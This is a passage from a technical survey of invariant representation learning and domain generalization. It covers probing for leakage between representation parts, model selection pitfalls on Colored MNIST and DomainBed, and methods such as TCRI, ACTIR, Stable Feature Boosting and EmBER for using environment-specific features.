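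Under the camera shift in PushCube, SplitJEPA scored 71.5%, compared with 48.0% for R3M and 25.0% for LeJEPA. LeJEPA is a weak baseline because it scored only 67.3% without any shift, with a spread of 20 points between runs, and had no matched pairs. SplitJEPA's pairs include views of the same scene from two cameras, which gave it direct evidence during training that the viewpoint does not matter.

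Removing one loss at a time gives a cleaner comparison. Without the invariance loss, PushCube success under the combined shift dropped from 64.5% to 15.7%, while success without a shift stayed at 98.7%. Without the prediction loss, success under the combined shift was 54.0%, and the difference from 64.5% is smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the matched pairs used in the invariance loss. The theorem explains little of this robustness, because the pairs are only approximate and nothing ensures that the state is Gaussian or that its factors persist equally.

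The variety of the pairs mattered more on PickCube, the harder task. Removing the mechanism that adds variety across runs lowered PickCube's success rate under both the camera shift and the combined shift. PushCube's success rate under the combined shift was 67.0% without the mechanism, no worse than with it.

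## Measuring the separation and choosing settings

SplitJEPA uses simulations with known true factors to compute how much information has leaked from one part of the representation into the other. The true factors of a photograph are unknown, so researchers usually train probes, which are small classifiers, on the frozen representation to find out what information it holds.

### Four probes

The basic test has one probe for each combination of part and target:

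1. Freeze the encoder and compute both parts of the representation for images it has not seen.
2. On half of these images, train two probes to predict the label, one from the invariant part and one from the variant part. Train two more to predict the environment from the same two parts.
3. Measure the accuracy of each probe on the other half.
4. Repeat with shuffled labels and environments to see what accuracy chance gives.

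Norman and Meir ran a test of this kind on VIAE, their autoencoder with a separate encoder for each environment. They trained VIAE from scratch ten times, fitted linear probes each time, and tested the probes on new images from the two training environments. The environments differ in the position of a white square in SMNIST and in the colour of the digits in SCMNIST. The table gives mean accuracies.

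| Probe | Ideal | SMNIST | SCMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from invariant part | near 1 | 0.845 | 0.832 |
| Label from variant part | 0.1 (chance) | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Environment from invariant part | 0.5 (chance) | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Environment from variant part | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The invariant part kept most of the digit's identity, but some information leaked in both directions. On SCMNIST, the probe on the variant part predicted the correct digit more than three times as often as chance. The environment score of 0.583 is closer to chance, but the excess over 0.5 is unlikely to be luck, since the standard deviation over the ten runs was 0.055 and the standard error of the mean is therefore about 0.017.

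Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into minimum amounts of information. If a probe has accuracy a on K equally common classes, the representation holds at least

log₂K − h(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(K − 1)

bits about the class, where h(a) = −a log₂a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). For SCMNIST, this gives at least 0.32 of the digit's 3.32 bits in the variant part, and at least 0.02 of the environment's single bit in the invariant part. The true amounts may be larger.

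The perfect score for predicting the environment from the variant part is weak evidence, because the design of VIAE nearly guarantees it. Each image passes through the encoder for its environment, and training pulls the outputs of the two encoders towards different means. A probe could therefore tell which encoder produced a vector even if that encoder's output did not depend on the image.

Norman and Meir consider the near-chance environment score their most important result, but they concede that it does not guarantee that spurious features are absent. The score also does not cover the blue digits of the test environment, which were not in the probes' data.

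### What the probes can miss

A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum of the coordinates reveals. Suppose one coordinate of the invariant part has mean zero in both environments, but a standard deviation of 1 in one and 2 in the other. A linear probe on this coordinate does no better than 50%, while a probe that also receives its square can identify the environment 66% of the time. The penalty in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* compares an example with the average representations of two groups, so it could fail to detect the same difference. Training a small neural network alongside the linear probe is a simple precaution.

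The four probes can give misleading results on Colored MNIST even if they are perfect. The next table gives the best possible accuracy, in percent, on the two-bit model with the two training environments pooled.

| Target | Shape bit only | Colour bit only | Both bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 50 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Label | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Digit class | 100 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Colour | 67.5 | 100 | 100 |

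The environment probe is almost useless here, because red and green are equally common in both environments. Even when the representation contains both shape and colour, the probe can reach only 52.5% accuracy, so an invariant part could keep the colour of every digit and still pass this test. Giving the probe the true label helps a little, since it can then reach 55% if the representation contains colour but only 50% if it contains shape alone.

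The label probes are also easy to misread. Even with a perfect split, the variant part predicts the label better than the invariant part, at 85% compared with 75%. In SCMNIST, a high label score from the variant part indicates leakage only because the colours are unrelated to the digits.

Probing for colour directly can also mislead. Shape and colour both correlate with the label, so a probe can predict colour from shape with 67.5% accuracy even when the representation contains no colour. Colouring the probe's training and test images at random, with the encoder frozen, removes this correlation. A shape-only representation then scores 50% on colour, and a colour-only one scores 50% on digit class, so any accuracy above 50% is leakage.

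### Recolouring the same digit

A colour probe shows whether colour is present, but the final classifier might not use it. Passing each digit through the model once in red and once in green tests for use. The two quantities to record are how much the prediction changes and how far the invariant part moves, as a fraction of the typical distance between two different digits of the same colour.

Suppose a model recognises every digit, and let q again be the share of conflicts between shape and colour in which it follows shape. Shape and colour always conflict in one of the two versions of each digit, so recolouring changes the predicted class for a share 1 − q of the digits. This share is about 89% for ERM in the original experiment. A model that ignores colour but recognises shapes badly would also have a low test score, although recolouring would not change its predictions.

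The measurement should include changes in the score as well as in the class. In the case where Kamath and colleagues found false solutions to IRMv1's condition, recolouring never changes the class, but for a digit with shape +1 it moves the score from 0.96 to 0.29 under the false solution and from 0.94 to 0.45 under ERM. The shape rule's score stays at 0.8.

### Swapping parts before decoding

If the model has a decoder, one test is to encode two images, swap their variant parts and decode the results. Each decoded image should show the digit from the image that supplied its invariant part, in the colour of the image that supplied its variant part.

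Swapping can expose leaks that don't show up in reconstruction. In the earlier example, the decoder recovered the same invariant factor, 2, from the leaky representations (3, 1) and (6, 2). Swapping the second numbers gives 3 − 2² = −1 and 6 − 1² = 5 instead, so the content of both pictures changes.

However, this test can miss colour information that is duplicated in both parts, because the decoder may learn to read the colour only from the variant part, and the swapped pictures will still look correct. The duplicate can be found by training a second decoder on the invariant part alone, using randomly coloured digits, and checking whether it restores the colours.

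Both *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* and Norman and Meir evaluate their swaps from example pictures. A more informative test would be to run a digit classifier and a colour detector on thousands of swapped pictures and report how often each property came from the correct source.

### Comparing label frequencies at each score

Recolouring and colour probes require knowing that colour is the spurious feature, but comparing label frequencies requires only environment labels. To compare them, we sort held-out examples into groups with similar scores and compute each group's mean label in each environment. If the predictor is invariant, each group's mean should be the same across environments. The table shows the result for the two-bit model, with labels of −1 and +1.

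| Rule and score | Mean label at β = 0.1 | Mean label at β = 0.2 | Mean label at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, score 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.846 | −0.5 |
| ERM, score −0.308 | −0.5 | −0.143 | 0.929 |
| Shape rule, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ERM fails the comparison in the two training environments, so its failure can be detected without the reversed environment. With 1,000 held-out images per environment, the difference at a score of −0.308 is about 3.5 standard errors. A constant prediction passes the comparison, so accuracy must be assessed too.

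### Why validation favours colour

These tests can reject a bad model, but they don't determine the penalty weight or when to stop training. The standard approach is to hold out some data from the training environments and keep the model with the highest accuracy on it. On Colored MNIST, this favours models that rely on colour. A model that recognises every digit scores 85 − 10q percent on the pooled training environments, so the validation score is highest at q = 0, where the model always follows colour when it conflicts with shape. Increasing the penalty therefore lowers the validation score whenever it makes the model rely more on shape.

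This is why validation would have chosen a penalty weight of 0 in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*. The paper notes that such a conflict between validation and test accuracy is unusual, citing a study of 172 datasets in which accuracy on familiar and new data often rose together. In those cases ordinary validation is a reasonable guide, but there is also less of a shortcut for an invariance penalty to remove.

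Early stopping has the same problem. During the warm-up, when the penalty is weak, the network can learn to use colour and approach 85% validation accuracy. Once the penalty takes effect, accuracy falls towards 75%. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy therefore tends to come from before the penalty took effect.

Kamath and colleagues describe how the original IRM experiment avoided this problem. For IRM, the experimenters trained networks with random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. They chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, which Kamath and colleagues consider a significant advantage for IRM. Because the selection used test accuracy, the published IRM score of 66.9% shows that some setting works, but not that anyone could have found it without labelled test data. In 2021, Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled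 way to choose the penalty weight.

In their own runs on the standard task, selecting a network using the training environments would have given one with a notably higher test loss than always predicting 0.

Choosing the penalty weight by the penalised objective instead of accuracy does not work either. For a given model, lowering the weight never raises the objective, so comparing objectives across weights favours a weight of 0.

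A separate validation environment helps only if colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of its images, because the shape rule is then more accurate there than the colour rule. Neither training environment of Colored MNIST meets this condition. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports that, on another set of coloured digits, selection on a held-out training environment passed over many models from the paper's own method that had test accuracies above 90%.

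The label-frequency comparison can also serve as a filter, by discarding models whose label frequencies differ between training environments by more than sampling error and keeping the most accurate of the rest. In the two-bit model, this removes ERM and the colour rule, then selects the shape rule over a constant. The filter uses no test data, but it needs environments that differ clearly and enough held-out examples to detect the difference. Among trained networks, there may also be no candidate that passes.

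### DomainBed's three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. They built DomainBed to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, using three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data pooled from the training environments. It assumes that the test data will be similar.
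- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model for each training environment, leaving that environment out and then testing on it. It retrains the setting with the best average on all the training environments. It assumes that training and test environments come from a common distribution of environments.
- Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid benchmark. To limit its advantage, they allowed only one look per setting, at the end of training.

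"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment. It then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 networks. Repeating the search, rather than only the final training run, shows how much a result depends on lucky settings.

The next table gives percent accuracy on Colored MNIST's reversed environment after training on the other two. The MMD method matches the distributions of representations across environments.

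| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| IRM | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 37.4 |
| CORAL | 10.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MMD | 10.5 | 22.8 | 50.2 |

The rule for selecting settings matters more than the method. IRM's random search produced networks that scored about 65%, but training-domain validation selected networks that relied on colour instead. Oracle selection also raised ERM from 10% to 30%, so comparing an oracle-tuned method with an untuned ERM overstates the method's advantage.

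Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve the problem because there are only two training environments, and removing one leaves IRM without a second environment for comparison. The network also learns to use colour from the remaining environment, and this works well on the environment left out. CORAL and MMD score higher under this rule, but their scores are unreliable, with standard errors of 6.8 and 10.5 points.

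DomainBed also tests on each of the other two environments in turn, and every method scores between 71% and 74% with training-domain validation. The training data then include the reversed environment, so colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images and does little to help ERM predict it. Averaged over all three test environments, ERM scores 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. These averages hide both methods' complete failure on the reversed environment, which is the one that tests for reliance on colour.

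Leave-one-domain-out validation fails differently when the reversed environment is in the training data. A network that learns colour in one environment correctly classifies only 10% or 20% of images from the other. A setting too weak for the network to learn anything scores 50%, so validation ranks it higher. This may explain why ERM's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46% on the two easier test environments.

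### What DomainBed found across datasets

Averaged over all seven datasets, ERM did about as well as the best specialised method under every rule.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

When settings are chosen using the test environment (oracle selection), IRM's slight lead over ERM comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM averaged 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

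Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They suspect the gains came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. Specialised methods might benefit from the same changes, they add, so the comparison with older results does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The comparison within DomainBed isolates it by giving every method the same networks and search budget.

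DomainBed shows that invariance penalties seldom improve on a well-tuned ERM when the appearance of images changes. It provides less evidence on whether they help when a strong shortcut reverses, because according to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST is the only one of its seven datasets where the environment clearly changes the relation between image and label. In the others, the environment mostly changes what the images look like.

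### Source error as a guide to test error

*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) shows the selection problem in more detail. It plots error in the training environments against error in the test environment for many checkpoints of its method, causal robust optimisation (CRO). CRO trains a classifier against an adversary that alters the representation to simulate plausible new environments.

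When the test environment was one of the two where colour usually matches the label, the training-environment and test errors were nearly equal. When it was the reversed environment, checkpoints with the same training-environment error had widely different test errors, and many with training-environment errors of 0.35 to 0.42 had test errors of only 0.22 to 0.30.

A classifier that ignored colour would have the same expected error in every environment. These checkpoints have clearly lower error in the reversed environment, so they use colour in the opposite direction. The plot therefore confirms that source error is a poor guide, but low test error on this benchmark does not prove invariance either.

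CRO reached 76.0% accuracy in the reversed environment with training-domain validation, while the 14 DomainBed methods compared with it, including ERM and IRM, scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. A network that followed colour would have had a source error of about 0.15 and would have been selected. CRO's training must therefore have eliminated such networks from the candidates, unlike the random search for IRM. This suggests that training-domain validation is safe if every candidate already avoids the shortcut.

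CRO has its own settings that researchers cannot check with source-like data. One of them, the transplant dimension, controls how much of the 128-dimensional representation the adversary may alter. In the reversed environment, the error stayed near 0.23 for values up to 113, then rose to about 0.9 at 128. In the two easier environments, it stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 for all values, so a researcher who tested only on those would have missed the increase.

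Jalaldoust and Bareinboim made the same plot for PACS. Source errors were all between 0.02 and 0.05, while test errors ranged from about 0.02 to 0.34. A one-percentage-point difference in source error is therefore a weak basis for choosing between models on PACS too.

A more elaborate selection rule may not help. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared rules for choosing among 64 settings of an ordinary image classifier. The new rule took the 16 settings with the best pooled validation scores, left out each training environment in turn, and chose the setting for which average accuracy minus the standard deviation across environments was highest. This favours settings that work consistently well.

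Zaveri could see test results on two datasets while designing the rule, then finalized it before evaluating it on two others. Across 14 new test environments, the rule's average accuracy was 0.10 percentage points higher than pooled validation's (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). It did better in five environments and worse in nine. In all 14, the chosen setting had a better consistency score on the training environments, as intended, but this did not reliably improve test accuracy. The interval allows for a modest benefit or harm, and the experiment did not involve invariance penalties.

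### What to report

Published scores are hard to compare without details of the environments and the selection rule. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), ERM with oracle selection scored 16.3% in the reversed environment when the added environment had colour matching the label 70% of the time. It scored 52.6% when colour was usually wrong in the added environment. The average over all four test environments hardly differed, at 59% and 61%.

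A report on a split representation should therefore include the following:

- The environments. State how strongly each suspected spurious feature predicts the label in every training, validation and test environment. Give the score for each test environment, including the worst, as well as the average.
- The selection rule. Name the data used to choose the penalty weight, and list the settings tried. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports both training-domain and oracle selection, which lets readers see the difference.
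- The stopping rule. It can differ from the rule for other settings. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) stops training according to validation on the source environments but selects models with a test-domain oracle.
- The baseline. Give ERM the same network, data augmentation, number of trials and selection rule, and include a penalty weight of 0 in the search.
- The experimental setup. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes a large drop in the scores of identical methods to differences between DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST and the original experiment. Scores from the two do not belong in one ranking.
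- The variation. Repeat the search for settings as well as the final training run, and give the spread of the results.
- The probes. Report all four label and environment scores, the scores expected by chance and from a perfect split, and the type of probe. If the spurious feature is known, add a direct probe for it on data where it is unrelated to the label.
- The effect of changes. Report how much predictions change when only the spurious feature changes, how often swapped parts decode correctly, and how far label frequencies at the same score differ between environments.

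## Deciding what to do with the variant part

Once an encoder has separated the two parts, a classifier can ignore the variant part, refit its use of that part to each new environment, or use it in one fixed way that works well on average. The two-bit model shows how these options are related. Shape and colour are independent once the label is known, so their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1:

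log-odds of Y = 1.10 · X₁ + w · X₂, where w = ln((1 − β)/β).

The weight on shape is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in every environment. The weight on colour, w, is 2.20 at β = 0.1, 1.39 at β = 0.2 and −2.20 at β = 0.9. Discarding the variant part sets w to 0. Adapting means estimating w in the new environment, while averaging uses one value for all environments. ERM averages, which gives w = 1.73, the weight for the pooled β of 0.15.

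### What discarding costs

The table gives accuracy in percent on the two-bit model. The middle column shows the accuracy of someone who knows how colour relates to the label in the test environment.

| Colour flip rate β | Shape only | Both bits, link known | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 90 | 10 |

If the colour noise β is known to be 0.1, colour alone gives 90% accuracy and digit shape alone gives 75%, so discarding colour lowers accuracy by 15 points. The loss is the same at β = 0.9, because colour is just as informative once its meaning is reversed. Between β = 0.25 and β = 0.75, discarding colour doesn't lower accuracy, because shape is the stronger evidence whenever the two conflict. In that range, colour only slightly improves the predicted probabilities.

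Discarding the variant part also loses nothing when the spurious feature only repeats information in the stable one. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, give the example of predicting hospital readmission. Severity of illness causes both readmission and a long stay, so length of stay adds no information once severity is known. They call such cases easy because ERM is enough to solve them. Colored MNIST is a hard case because its colours are not redundant.

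### Learning both parts and using one

Learning the variant part can help define the invariant part, even if the final classifier uses only the invariant part. Salaudeen and Koyejo train two encoders, Φ for the stable features and Ψ for the spurious ones, and use only Φ at test time. Their regulariser enforces independence between Φ and Ψ given the label within each environment, a property they call target conditioned representation independence (TCRI). Earlier work enforced a similar independence but needed direct observations of the spurious feature.

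The first version of the method, in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, minimises the average over training environments of

a · Rₑ(θ∘Φ) + (1 − a) · Rₑ(θₑ∘(Φ, Ψ)) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(θ∘Φ)‖ + κ · D(Φ, Ψ | Y).

- The first term is the loss of a classifier θ that sees only Φ and is the same in every environment.
- The second is the loss of a classifier θₑ that sees both parts and may differ between environments. It rewards the encoders for jointly keeping everything that predicts the label.
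- The third is an IRM penalty, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to θ.
- The fourth measures dependence between the parts among examples with the same label. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which checks whether pairs of examples that are similar in Φ also tend to be similar in Ψ.

A representation can satisfy the IRM penalty while holding only some of the stable features, and the independence term addresses this weakness. Suppose two causes add up to produce the label. Once the label is known, a high value of one cause implies a low value of the other, so putting one in Φ and the other in Ψ would make the two parts dependent given the label, which the term penalizes. This argument fails for stable features that are effects of the label. For example, two symptoms of a disease may be independent given the diagnosis, and the encoder could then put one in Φ and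 the other in Ψ without penalty.

Salaudeen and Koyejo state that, under their assumptions and provided that Φ and Ψ together hold all the hidden features, Φ recovers the stable features if and only if TCRI holds. But independence is symmetric, so in the two-bit model it is also satisfied when Φ holds colour and Ψ holds shape. Something else has to determine which part is which. In the first version, the IRM penalty does this, but it fails if the spurious feature also gives an invariant predictor in training, a failure acknowledged in that version. A researcher can look for this case by checking whether the classifiers θₑ are interchangeable between environments.

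### Adapting with a few labels

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, keep the variant part for use in the new environment. Their method, ACTIR, assumes the causal set-up of Wang and Veitch described earlier, in the case where the label causes the input. The prediction in environment e, on the log-odds scale, is

fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑh(X),

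where g is the invariant block, h is the adjustable block and Mₑ is a linear map with its own values in each environment. One network produces both blocks.

The formula for the two-bit model shows why this form separates the features. In Jiang and Veitch's training environments, colour matches the label in 95% and 70% of images, so the best weights on colour are 2.94 and 0.85, while the best weight on shape is 1.10 in both. Only h can have a different weight in each environment, so a model with colour in g and shape in h could not reach the lowest loss in both.

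The training objective combines the loss of g alone with the loss of fₑ. To avoid refitting Mₑ from scratch at every step, it penalises the gradient of the environment's loss with respect to Mₑ, much as IRMv1 does with its fixed classifier. The loss inside this gradient includes a second penalty, which discourages dependence between the blocks given the label. For blocks A and B it is the size of

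E[A · (B − E[B | Y])].

This is zero if A and B are independent given Y. If B is the colour bit and A contains shape plus k times the colour bit, it equals 0.19k in the first environment and 0.84k in the second, so it detects the leak. It measures only covariance, so it would miss some nonlinear dependence. Jiang and Veitch accept this because general tests of conditional independence are hard to compute.

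For a new environment, they fine-tune the final linear layer on a few labelled examples. The table shows test accuracy in percent when colour matches the label in 10% of cases, before and after fine-tuning on ten labelled examples. The two-bit columns use simulated data with the same label noise. MAML is a general method for training networks that adapt quickly to new tasks.

| Method | Two bits, before | Two bits, after | Digits, before | Digits, after |
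|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 11.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 74.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| MAML | 17.1 | 44.0 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| ACTIR | 74.8 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 85.3 |

IRM gains nothing from fine-tuning because its representation no longer contains colour. ERM's representation still contains colour, but 20 small steps on ten examples barely change its classifier. ACTIR gains about 15 points on both tasks, close to the theoretical loss of 15 points from discarding colour.

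Ten labels are enough here because colour and label are so strongly linked. When colour mismatches the label 90% of the time, there is a 99.8% chance that most of the ten examples will show the reversal. A weaker link would require more labels, and so would a variant part with many dimensions. Jiang and Veitch also chose the settings for the digits on a validation environment where colour matched the label in only 20% of images. That avoids the selection problem described earlier, but few people have such an environment.

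### Adapting without labels

Labels from a new hospital or camera may be unavailable, while unlabelled images are plentiful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which uses the invariant part's predictions as labels for refitting the variant part.

The guesses cannot replace the true labels in ACTIR's objective. They come from the invariant predictor, so a model that combines both parts would fit the guesses best by giving the variant part no weight. SFB therefore trains a separate classifier to predict the guesses from the variant part alone. This classifier learns how colour relates to the guesses, so it needs a correction to capture how colour relates to the label.

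Let X_S be the stable features, X_U the unstable ones, and Y a label of 0 or 1. For each image, draw a guess Ŷ that equals 1 with probability P(Y = 1 | X_S). Write ε₀ for the probability that the guess is right when the label is 0, and ε₁ for the probability that it is right when the label is 1. The correction follows in three steps:

1. Split the guesses by the true label: P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, X_U) · P(Y = 1 | X_U) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, X_U) · P(Y = 0 | X_U).
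2. Assume that X_S and X_U are independent given the label in the new environment. The guess depends only on X_S, so X_U says nothing more about it once the label is known. The two probabilities of guessing 1 become ε₁ and 1 − ε₀, and the right-hand side simplifies to (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) · P(Y = 1 | X_U) + 1 − ε₀.
3. Solve for the unknown: P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Estimating the accuracies ε₀ and ε₁ does not require labels. If the invariant predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true frequencies, ε₁ is the mean of its squared probabilities divided by the mean of its probabilities. The divisor in step 3 is positive whenever the stable features carry any information about the label. Under the same independence assumption, the combined log-odds are the sum of the log-odds from the two parts minus the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

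In the two-bit model with β = 0.9, the invariant predictor gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.625. Among red images, 10% have label 1, but 40% of the guesses are 1. The correction recovers the right value, (0.4 − 0.375)/0.25 = 0.1. This raises the combined rule's accuracy from 75% to 90%, because without the correction colour would look like such weak evidence that the rule would follow shape whenever the two disagreed. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies any sampling error in the 40% by four. If shape were right in only 55% of cases, the factor would be 100, so a weak invariant predictor needs far more unlabelled data.

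The next table gives the results on coloured digits, averaged over three runs with standard errors of up to 2.9 points.

| Version | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Invariant part only | 70.6 |
| Refitted on guesses, no correction | 78.0 |
| With correction | 83.4 |
| With correction and calibrated guesses | 84.9 |
| The same, three rounds of guessing | 88.1 |
| Refitted on true labels | 89.0 |

Accuracy rises even without the correction, probably because a network is unsure about some digits, and weak evidence from colour can decide those. From the second round on, the guesses come from both parts and so depend directly on colour. Step 2 then no longer holds and the theoretical guarantee is lost, although accuracy improves. The method also depends on how good its invariant part is. With one alternative invariance penalty, the starting accuracy was 67.0%, and adaptation raised it only to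 77.0%, with a standard error of 6.6 points.

The independence assumption is essential. Eastwood and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent fair coins, X_S and X_U. The label could be 1 only when both coins are 1, or only when X_S is 1 and X_U is 0. Both versions produce the same unlabelled data and the same relation between the label and X_S, so no method can tell from this information how to use X_U to predict the label.

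The earlier variant of Colored MNIST, in which colour copies the digit class instead of the noisy label, has a similar effect. With a flip rate of 0.1, red images have label 1 in 70% of cases, and 70% of the guesses for them are also 1. No correction is necessary, but the formula gives (0.7 − 0.375)/0.25 = 1.3, which SFB clips to 1. The combined rule then follows colour in every image and is right 70% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone. Corrected values well outside the range from 0 to 1 are therefore a warning that the assumption is false.

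However, a violation in the raw inputs need not matter. In one of Eastwood and colleagues' simulations, the stable bit directly influences the unstable one, but SFB still improved from 74.9% to 88.6%. They suggest that the violation may be weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition may suffice. Another explanation, based on the simulation's equations, is that the encoder can learn to undo this influence. The unstable bit is the exclusive-or of the stable bit and a noisy copy of the label. The encoder receives both bits, so it can recover the noisy copy by taking their exclusive-or, and that copy is independent of the stable bit given the label. ACTIR scored only 43.5% in this simulation before adaptation, which Eastwood and colleagues attribute to its assumption that the label causes all the inputs.

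### When the environment changes the label itself

The methods so far assume that there is some stable relation between input and label. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei consider cases where there may be none. If hospitals apply different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the same X-ray can lead to different labels. Even with a representation that captures the disease perfectly, the label then still depends on the hospital, and in general no representation is fully invariant.

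They instead model the variation and average over it. Their model for a binary label is

log-odds of Y = bᵀf(x) + γₑ, with γₑ drawn from N(0, σ²).

The network f and the weights b are the same everywhere. The random intercept γₑ shifts every prediction in environment e by the same amount, as a more lenient diagnostic threshold would. Training maximises the likelihood of each environment's labels after integrating over γₑ:

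Σₑ log ∫ [ Πᵢ q(yᵢ | xᵢ, γ) ] · φ(γ) dγ,

where φ is the density of N(0, σ²) and the product runs over the examples in the environment. A new environment's intercept is unknown, so its predictions also average over γ. If bᵀf(x) is 2 and σ is 2, the probability of label 1 falls from 0.88 to about 0.78. The predicted class never changes, because the intercept is as likely to be positive as negative. The averaging affects only the confidence, although modelling γₑ in training can change what f learns.

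A simulation by Slavutsky and Blei shows why the variant part can help when the environment affects the label. Each environment has a hidden shift e. The cause c and the variant feature s each equal e plus separate noise, and the label is c + e plus noise. If e and each noise term have variance 1, using the value of c as the prediction gives a squared error of 2. The best rule based on c has an error of 1.5, and the best rule based on both c and s has an error of 1.33, because s gives more information about the shift. Knowing e as well as c would reduce the error to 1.

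In their runs, the random-intercept model had the lowest average risk of the learned methods and nearly matched the optimum when the shift was purely additive. This result is hard to derive from the model, which assumes that the intercept is independent of the input, but here both inputs depend on e. With 1,000 examples per environment, an exact fit should attribute the shift to the intercepts and predict c, which has an error of 2.

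Their coloured-digit test has two regimes. In both, the label depends on whether the digit is even or odd, and one colour appears on 5/8 of the even digits and 3/8 of the odd ones in every environment. In the first regime, colour has no effect on the label once parity is known. In the second, the colour more common on even digits raises the probability of label 1 by r and the other lowers it by r, starting from 0.75 for even digits and 0.25 for odd ones. The training environments have r = 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the test environments include r = 0 and reversed values down to −0.20. Slavutsky and Blei compared each method's accuracy with the best possible accuracy in each test environment. In both regimes, the random-intercept model came closest in every test environment, ahead of ERM, IRM, V-REx and a method based on calibration.

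These results are weak evidence of how the model uses colour. In the first regime, colour is redundant for a model that recognises the digit, which is the easy case of Salaudeen and Koyejo. In the second, the probability of label 1 is always at least 0.55 for even digits and at most 0.45 for odd ones. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow parity in every environment, whatever the colour, and using colour correctly cannot improve accuracy. All the networks trained for one pass through the data, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly each method learned to recognise digits. The quality of the predicted probabilities would be a better test, since colour does affect those.

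The intercept also describes only some of the ways environments differ. It cannot represent a change in w, the weight on colour, which is what changes in standard Colored MNIST. Slavutsky and Blei suggest richer random effects for future work.

### Weighting the training environments

Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, average over environments in a different way. Their method, EmBER, assumes that each example has a hidden state z, such as a patient's condition. Environments differ only in how common each state is. The way a state produces measurements and labels is the same everywhere. For a new input x, the prediction is

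P(y | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) ∫ P(y | z) · q(z | x, e) dz,

where the sum runs over the training environments and q is the learned distribution of the hidden state. "Empirical Bayes" refers to estimating this prior distribution from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

The weights P(e | x) matter because an input is evidence about its environment. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 90% in another, and that a test is positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. A positive test means a 25% chance of illness in the first hospital and 96% in the second. If a patient is equally likely to come from either hospital, a positive result comes from the second with probability 0.7. The weighted average is then 75%, which is correct for a patient whose hospital is unknown, whereas equal weights would give 61%.

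Slavutsky and colleagues tested EmBER on coloured digits with four hidden prototypes, each favouring different digits, colours and labels. Six training environments mix the prototypes in different proportions, and the test environment's mixture reverses the link between colour and label. EmBER's accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 74.7% for IRM, 68.4% for V-REx and 65.0% for ERM. Its results varied by 7.1 points, and its probabilities were better than IRM's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

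EmBER's clearest success was in distinguishing quasars from stars, with regions of the sky as environments. EmBER was 92.1% accurate and ERM 89.7%. For every test object, EmBER gave the largest weight to the same training region, the one whose brightness distribution looked most like the test data. In classifying colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, EmBER and IRM had nearly the same accuracy, 59.1% and 58.8%.

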